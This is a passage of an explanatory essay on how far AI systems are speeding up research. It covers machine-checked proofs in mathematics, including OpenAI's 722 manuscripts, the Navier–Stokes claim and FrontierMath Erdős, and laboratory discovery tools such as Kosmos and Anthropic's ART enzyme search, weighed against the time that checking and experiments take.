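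Steinhardt singled out mathematics for these reasons in his 2023 forecast. He expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. Since there are few mathematicians (he gave 3,000 for the United States), he thought copies of the model could produce at least ten times their yearly output every few days. This roughly holds after correcting his count of fast copies. The corrected number would do 14,400 years of work in three days, almost five times what 3,000 people do in a year. At five times human speed, the same chips would do about 74,000 years of work in three days, or about 25 times what those people do in a year.

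### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. Its users write out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A journal referee reads a proof that leaves out the routine steps and judges whether the author could fill them in. The kernel accepts no gaps, and its check takes little time compared with a referee's review.

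The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI agent that tried 353 formal statements based on problems posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős and resolved nine. One of the nine concerned the "density" of a set of whole numbers, a term with several meanings. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and the question remains open for a third. The nine results gave clear-cut solutions to four of Erdős's problems.

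The Lean version of a proof can also be far longer than the original. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that such translation was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. Models now do much of it, so their throughput helps with checking proofs as well as producing them.

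### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the one-prompt claim as unverified until others can run the model, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*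 reports.

If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems. It may have solved more, because OpenAI published only the results that the company judged significant enough. But some of the published results are only partial progress. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed, so that others can see the limits of its ability.

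These figures allow a rough test of Steinhardt's forecast. If each of his 3,000 mathematicians writes two papers a year, ten times their yearly output is 60,000 papers, or 83 times OpenAI's release. If failed attempts also took three hours each, the 4,000 problems took 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and 60,000 papers would take about a million hours. A company could finish in three days by running about 14,000 sessions at once, which OpenAI can probably already do. At the same success rate, however, it would need about 330,000 problems. The largest catalogue of Erdős's problems had 652 open ones in August 2026, so good problems may run out before computing capacity does.

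Several of the manuscripts concern famous problems, including some of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The following claims come from IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) and the reports already mentioned:

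| Subject of the claim | What a correct proof would establish |
|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | limits on how well any fast program can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems |
| Free group factors | whether certain infinite-dimensional algebras are really the same, a question from the 1940s |
| Riemann zeta function | no zeros with real part above 7/8 (the Riemann hypothesis puts all the important ones at exactly 1/2) |
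| Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions | a set with a line segment in every direction must be fully four-dimensional |
| Hodge conjecture | the conjecture holds for one family of shapes, the CM abelian varieties |
| Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | a key formula about elliptic curves holds in certain cases |

The results on the zeta function and the Hodge conjecture did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the paper on the zeta function to make it readable.

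Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had Lean proofs by late November. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, and warns that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

### What readers have found so far

The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae reports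 that outside experts found the sign error. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, because few people can have read many of the papers closely in so short a time.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority.

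In the second round of First Proof, a test on research problems with unpublished solutions, 30 experts refereed 39 machine-written proofs, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, checking the 722 manuscripts by hand would take about 550 referees. OpenAI's longer papers might need more, although referees could skip much of the work on those with Lean proofs.

Even choosing what to read is hard. The list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first.

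The way the papers are written slows checking further. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper solving one of his favourite problems. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), she adds that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence of an error, since a weaker model may fail to follow a correct proof.

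The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release, said its involvement did not validate the results. As of the end of November, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have publicly confirmed or refuted any of the famous claims in the table.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, forms a vortex that narrows, stretches and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

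The official problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Two say that an unforced flow always stays smooth, and the other two say that a flow can break down, possibly with a smooth outside force. OpenAI claims to have proved the last two. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force, which may be the more natural question.

About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt at once. They found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes produced 130 billion output tokens. By Steinhardt's standard of 500 tokens a minute, a person would need almost 500 years to think that much. If the output is spread evenly over the agents and the 88 hours, each agent produced 41 tokens a second, nearly the same as Steinhardt's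 forecast of 42 for 2030.

At that speed, a single agent could do only about 18 days' worth of continuous human thought in 88 hours. The question had been open for about 90 years, so either the agents gained a great deal from working in parallel or the model had ideas that people had missed. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem, and OpenAI's staff used software to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. But nobody has reported what one agent could do with 10,000 times as long, so it's unclear how much the number of agents contributed.

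The agents also built on work by people and benefited from human choices about where to look. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Its agents first solved the Euler problem, a related problem without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

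The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to solve a different version of the Euler problem. They allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this and says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

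Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute says the problem is "apparently" solved and the proof still needs review. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### Repeated attempts at 68 problems

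The mathematician Terence Tao criticised this kind of evidence in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He said that companies announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out how many attempts they made, what these cost, how much people helped and how much of the solution was already in the literature. An announced solution therefore gives little idea of how likely the system was to find it.

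FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to measure this properly. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He chose them for difficulty and interest, and required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt at every conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none. (It also disproved a third, Problem 1, but that cost $405 and so did not count.)

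Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many of them with larger budgets. The totals, including the original run, were as follows:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Seven more conjectures are missing from the table because the model did not complete repeated attempts at them.

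GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had the same independent 7% chance of success, three attempts at a conjecture would solve it with probability 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%, and the model would have solved around 12 of the 61 conjectures. It solved five, because ten of its 14 successes were on the same two conjectures. Success varied more between conjectures than between attempts at the same conjecture.

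The formula works better when applied to one conjecture at a time. One success in three attempts at Problem 548 suggests a chance of about a third per attempt, which would give ten attempts a 98% chance of solving it. For any one of the 56 unsolved conjectures, three failures are weak evidence, since a conjecture with a one-in-three chance would still go unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time. But the 172 failures together suggest that the average chance was very low. Even if it were only 2%, the probability of 172 failures in a row would be about 3%.

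Repetition also became expensive. The two solutions in the original run cost roughly $10,000 each when the failed attempts are included. All five cost over $220,000 in total, or $44,000 each. Some of the extra money went to arguments the model had already found. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same and that the six disproofs of Problem 74 contained only three distinct arguments.

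A stronger model may have achieved more than all these repetitions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. At least five of the 17 must be conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve in two or more attempts. Bloom picked them before anyone knew the answers, and OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of them, so they are the best independent evidence that the release contains substantial mathematics.

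### Solutions that were already in the library

In October 2025, a year before OpenAI's release, Kevin Weil, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

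The searches were still useful, and they illustrate what a model gains from wide reading. Solutions to old problems can be hard to find because they are scattered across journals under different terms, sometimes as a remark in a paper about something else. A scientist who reads 250 papers a year is unlikely to come across them. A model can search far more papers and recognise the same problem in different words. Bloom could then read the ten papers and confirm what they contained, which is much easier than refereeing ten new proofs.

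The same ability makes it harder to judge whether a model's own proofs are new. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and at first said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI said that each result had cost less than $2,000 in computing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

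### Correct, new and important

A proof's correctness, novelty and importance have to be checked separately. Lean can establish that a proof is correct. Checking whether it is new requires searching the literature, which models are good at, and then judging how far the proof goes beyond earlier work. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. Importance depends on what other mathematicians can do with the result, and no program can score that reliably. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a related set of open problems relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort results by significance.

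Bloom's experience with the Erdős problems shows that a proof can be correct and new without being very important. Many of the problems that AI solved early on were obscure, and people had forgotten them until his website made them popular. The solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. Most were not very important, and a system that tries hundreds of neglected problems will find many like them. AI has also solved problems that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, such as the unit distance conjecture, which Bloom calls a watershed.

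In late 2025, Tao thought that AI's most immediate use was to speed up tedious tasks such as searching the literature, rather than to solve the hardest open problems. He thought it could help to "industrialize" mathematics, though people would still have to review the results and fit them into existing research. Results on the unit distance conjecture and Navier–Stokes have since shown that models can also solve some of the hardest problems. His point about reviewing has held up better, judging by the reception of the 722 manuscripts.

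Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, writes that finding the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving them. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. In FrontierMath Erdős, people supplied all the questions, but the model may have generated some of those in the October release. Several mathematicians suggested this because some questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

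Mathematicians disagree about what a proof contributes before anyone understands it. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics began on the day of the October release. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought that the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing" but that mathematicians could not yet learn much from it. Buckmaster hopes that a deeper understanding of the equations would give people new tools for studying turbulence and the lift on aircraft wings, but knowing only that a flow can break down doesn't provide those tools.

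A proof that Lean has checked is useful even if nobody has read it, because other mathematicians can rely on the theorem and those trying to prove the opposite can stop. Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is 7 instead of the 8 in {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known sets had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

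Its proof doesn't show how large n has to be for a given fraction. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. He thinks a little more work could also give the required sizes of n. His account is informal, and he and Adamczewski regard it as a placeholder until human experts write a full paper. Bloom already knew this problem well, and most of the 372 families in OpenAI's release will need a reader with similar knowledge of a different problem.

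## Laboratory science: fast reading and slow experiments

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed a medical treatment without doing any experiments. He had found 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood, for example by letting it flow more easily, and 34 on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose their blood supply in the cold. He inferred that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's. Nobody had published this idea, and following the articles' references would not have revealed it, because the two groups of researchers did not cite each other.

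The reasoning takes a single step: if A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. The reading is also manageable, since academics reported spending 32 minutes on each article, and at that rate 59 articles take about 31 hours. The hard part was bringing these particular articles together. A specialist who reads 250 articles a year would probably never see both groups, whereas a model trained on much of the medical literature may well have processed both. This makes Swanson's discovery the clearest example of what a machine could gain from reading widely.

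Swanson's idea still needed a test. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which doctors randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules of fish oil a day or an olive-oil placebo. When the first results came out in 1988, Swanson quoted the doctors' conclusion that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay attacks. The full results showed a benefit only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

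The trial was small, with 16 patients in each group. A trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, so this one could reliably detect only a difference of one standard deviation or more, which is a large effect for a food supplement. Detecting a benefit a fifth that size would have required about 400 patients in each group. More than two years passed between Swanson's hypothesis and the full results.

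### Why models had found so few links

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist he was interviewing why language models had not made discoveries like Swanson's. Patel said the models had memorised most of human knowledge, and that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that a cure for one condition might also treat another. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), the blogger recalls joking at the time that the models probably had made such discoveries and nobody had asked them. By 2025 the blogger was less sure, and Patel reported that he had received no good answers.

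The essayist Gwern suggests that models lack the background thinking in which people have spontaneous insights. A model does nothing between requests, and it doesn't learn from what it works on. He proposes a "day-dreaming loop", in which one model repeatedly picks two concepts at random and looks for a link between them. Another model discards the worthless ideas and saves the rest for later combinations. He expects this to be expensive because so few pairs would produce a useful idea.

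Generating the ideas may be feasible. Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs, so considering every pair at 1,000 tokens each would take about 50 billion tokens, less than half of what OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Sorting the ideas is harder. If 100 of the pairs contained a real discovery, and the second model accepted all of these and 1% of the rest, it would pass on about 500,000 worthless ideas along with the 100 good ones. A computer could check many of them if they were in mathematics, but in medicine each might need its own trial.

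The newsletter Understanding AI gives an explanation similar to Gwern's, that models seem unable to form new hunches about information they encounter after training. One of its readers added that people trust an expert's hunches because the expert has acted on earlier ones and faced the consequences when they were wrong.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a broader complaint in a 2025 essay summarised on Slashdot. He wrote that AI only fills in the blanks between existing facts, and that real breakthroughs require it to question what it has learned and ask unexpected questions. He may be right about the greatest discoveries, but his complaint doesn't address Patel's example, which, like Swanson's discovery, requires only filling in blanks.

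People miss such links too. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace saw that nature could do something similar. Patel's question also applies somewhat less to mathematics now, because models have since combined known techniques to solve problems that had been open for decades.

In biology, the best-known early answer to Patel came from Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that generates hypotheses through repeated cycles of reasoning but does not perform or analyse experiments. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread among different species of bacteria. Within two days, it suggested that these pieces of DNA use tails taken from various viruses. His group had worked this out over several years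 but had not yet published it.

The result looked less surprising once it emerged that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same group reported that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The remaining step was to recognize that they could take tails from a wider range of viruses than the group had first assumed. Penadés told New Scientist that all the parts of the answer were already in print, though scattered. The hypothesis is therefore similar to Swanson's, except that Swanson had to find the two literatures himself, while Penadés knew which question to ask and which paper mattered. Penadés's group had also already done the experiments that showed the answer to be right.

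### Kosmos and its months of work

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, reads papers and analyses data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a goal, and it runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that search the literature or write programs to analyse the data. It adds their findings to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. An academic who reads 250 papers a year would need six years to read that many.

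Mitchener and colleagues, many of whom work for Edison, estimated in two ways how much human work a Kosmos run replaces. One estimate assumes that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, and works 174 hours a month. At that rate, the 1,500 papers take 375 hours and the 166 analyses take 332. The total of 707 hours is about 4.1 months of work, or nearly 60 times as long as Kosmos takes.

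More than half of that total is reading that no expert would do. Someone who knows the field might read 50 papers carefully and run 20 analyses. At 32 minutes a paper and about two hours an analysis, that would take about 67 hours, or less than two weeks of work. The estimate measures how much work Kosmos does, so it would be just as high if most of the reading were useless.

The other estimate avoids this problem. Mitchener and colleagues asked academic groups how long they would have needed to reach the findings themselves, and the seven answers averaged 6.1 months. But the groups were collaborators on the project, and people are not very good at estimating the time needed for work they haven't done. Their answers suggest diminishing returns. The estimated time only doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, so each of the last 15 cycles added, on average, about a third as much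 as each of the first five. The groups did report that the number of valuable findings rose steadily with the number of cycles.

To measure accuracy, scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Basis of the statement | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
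| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Accuracy was lowest for interpretations, which matter most for a discovery. With only 19 of them, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. In one run, it looked for links between a group of five genes and 12 proteins that regulate genes, and found one link with a p-value of 0.042. If none of the 12 had a real link, independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Unless Kosmos corrected for the number of tests, this result is weak evidence by itself, though other datasets supported part of the explanation Kosmos built on it.

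Checking takes up some of the time that Kosmos saves. A run produces three or four accounts of possible discoveries with about 25 claims each, roughly 88 in all. Mitchener and colleagues allow 15 minutes for reading a paper and two hours for doing an analysis. If checking a claim from the literature takes 15 minutes and checking any other takes two hours, a scientist would need about 134 hours to check everything, assuming the same mix of claims as in the table. Together with the 12-hour run, that makes 146 hours, so the speed-up falls from nearly 60 times to about five. A scientist could save time by checking only the most promising claims, but would first have to recognise them.

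Kosmos also depends on experiments that people have already done. In one test, it received measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and reproduced the main conclusion of the scientists who had collected the data. It then tried to rule out another explanation, that the brains were making certain molecules from scratch. No further analysis of the data could have settled this, because they recorded how much of each chemical was present but not how fast the brain was making it.

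Kosmos's most original finding is that a family of genes becomes less active with age in neurons in the part of the brain where one of the signs of Alzheimer's disease first appears. These genes keep a certain fatty molecule on the inner side of the cell's membrane. If the molecule reaches the outside, the brain's immune cells may eat the neuron. Mitchener and colleagues saw the same pattern in another laboratory's mice and a similar one in people with Alzheimer's. These results support the finding but don't show that the genes' decline in activity causes neurons to die. Testing that might involve restoring the genes' activity in mice and letting them grow old. The oldest mice in the data were 28 months old, so the experiment could take about two years, compared with 12 hours to generate the hypothesis.

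### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen thesis

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and scientists turned it into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic wants to know whether AI can find more oddities like it.

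Large DNA databases suit this approach because nobody can look at everything in them. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that standard software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses anything unusual outside those features. An expert looking directly at the sequences can notice such things, but the databases double in size every four years.

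Yoon and colleagues asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, using about 210 million tokens. The agents picked 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, next to the gene for an enzyme from a very large virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Yoon and colleagues named the system ART.

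Anthropic says that such a search takes an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The agents' advantage came from their number. They used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, which is about three tokens a second for each of the 950 agents, or roughly a third of Steinhardt's figure for human thought. The agents presumably spent much of the time waiting for other software. At Steinhardt's rate, a person would need 7,000 hours to get through that many tokens, or more than three working years. An expert who finishes in weeks or months must skip nearly all of that material, and might miss the important repeats.

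Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He says his group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He had worked with Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

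Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Yoon and colleagues also say that their records show Claude finding the repeats by examining the DNA directly. Those records are evidence that Claude looked at the sequence, but they can't show whether something in its training made it more likely to notice the pattern, and outsiders can't check the training data.

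If Anthropic is right, Claude independently reached in less than a day a result that experts had considered worth years of study. The search would be little evidence of what a model can discover alone if Mestre's suspicion is right. Either way, the 21 hours are not comparable with his four years, because his group was studying the system as well as looking for it, and Anthropic has only begun to study it.

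Anthropic's scientists have shown that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules, but nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were very interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. The enzyme was already known, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes, so the new parts are the repeats and a neighbouring gene of unknown function.

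### What faster thinking cannot hurry

The best-known forecast of how far AI could speed up biology comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He therefore assumes better thinking and more copies as well as greater speed. He repeats the speed range in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

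Amodei lists several factors that would limit how fast such a model could make progress. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Some questions lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in intelligence would extend predictions only slightly further ahead. Legal rules and habits slow many projects, often for good reasons, and the laws of physics set absolute limits.

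Despite this list, Amodei expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most discoveries of this kind don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

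The delay over CRISPR is good evidence for Amodei, because it resembles the gap that Swanson found between two literatures. The evidence about skill is weaker, because scientists who make one great discovery usually get more money, better equipment and better students, which would help them make another even if the first had been lucky. Amodei's arithmetic also requires the rest of biology to keep up. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, progress is 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). Amodei gets to ten times by assuming that most other progress follows from the major discoveries.

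He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. If each takes six months, a lab can run two in a row in a year and 20 in a decade.

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2008 that people who expected rapid progress from superhuman intelligence were guilty of "thinkism", the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. In his view, no mind could work out how the body ages just by reading and thinking about everything published, because most of the necessary facts aren't there. Finding them requires experiments, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the cells being studied.

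Amodei agrees with much of this. He says he means a virtual biologist who runs experiments through robots or human assistants, as the head of a laboratory does, and not a program that only analyses data. Kelly's argument is strongest against people who expect discoveries from reading alone. Swanson's hypothesis shows that the literature contains some undiscovered facts, but even that hypothesis needed a trial.

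Other critics accept that AI will run experiments and still expect slower progress. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that turning intelligence into discoveries takes instruments, institutions and real-world data. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* points out that even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes of unknown function. It recommends faster experiments and better measuring tools. Since an AI might invent those tools, the article disagrees with Amodei less than it seems to.

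In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A hospital may take years to change how it works even after a better method exists. Amodei replies that, in medicine, people generally use new drugs once regulators approve them. That seems right for drugs that work well, but they still take years to reach approval.

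Some LessWrong readers of Amodei's essay thought he was too cautious because he assumes AI will stop improving at about the level of the best people. They argued that far more intelligent systems would find ways around most of the limits he lists, and that humanlike robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably keep getting smarter, but that the extra intelligence will matter less and less because other factors will limit the pace of progress. Neither he nor his readers have much evidence on this, since nobody has observed an AI that intelligent working in a laboratory.

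### The arithmetic of a drug programme

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI, argues that slow experiments would hold back even very fast minds, but that more intelligent minds would learn more from each experiment and run more at once.

To compare the effects of faster thinking and better experiments, take a hypothetical drug programme that lasts ten years, with round numbers for each stage:

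| Stage | Now | Thinking 100 times as fast | Half the experiments and a one-year trial as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, planning and analysis | 2.5 years | 9 days | 9 days |
| Laboratory and animal experiments | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| Human trials and approval | 5 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Total | 10 years | 7.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Speed-up | none | 1.3 times | 4.4 times |

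Thinking at 10 times human speed instead of 100 would lower the results only slightly, to 1.3 and 4.0 times, so the wide range in Amodei's speed estimate hardly affects his forecast. Nearly all of the gain in the last column comes from needing fewer and shorter experiments.

The year for trials and approval is Amodei's estimate for a drug that works very well. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need huge studies to be sure of the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. By the rule of thumb for the fish-oil trial, a drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth as many patients. Very effective products can be approved quickly, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were in nine months, but governments had made those vaccines an emergency priority, and infections were common enough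 for a trial to get results within months. A drug that slows ageing would need a much longer trial, however well it worked, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the outcome.

Speeding up a programme is also different from producing more drugs. If N programmes run at once, each takes T years and each succeeds with probability p, the number of new drugs per year is

N × p / T.

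Faster thinking by itself reduces T from 10 years to 7.5, so the yearly number of drugs rises by a third. With fewer experiments and shorter trials, it rises to 4.4 times the original number. If the AI also chose better drugs and raised p from one in ten to one in three, the same number of programmes would produce nearly 15 times as many drugs. That is more than the tenfold increase Amodei expects, and it doesn't require any more laboratories or patients.

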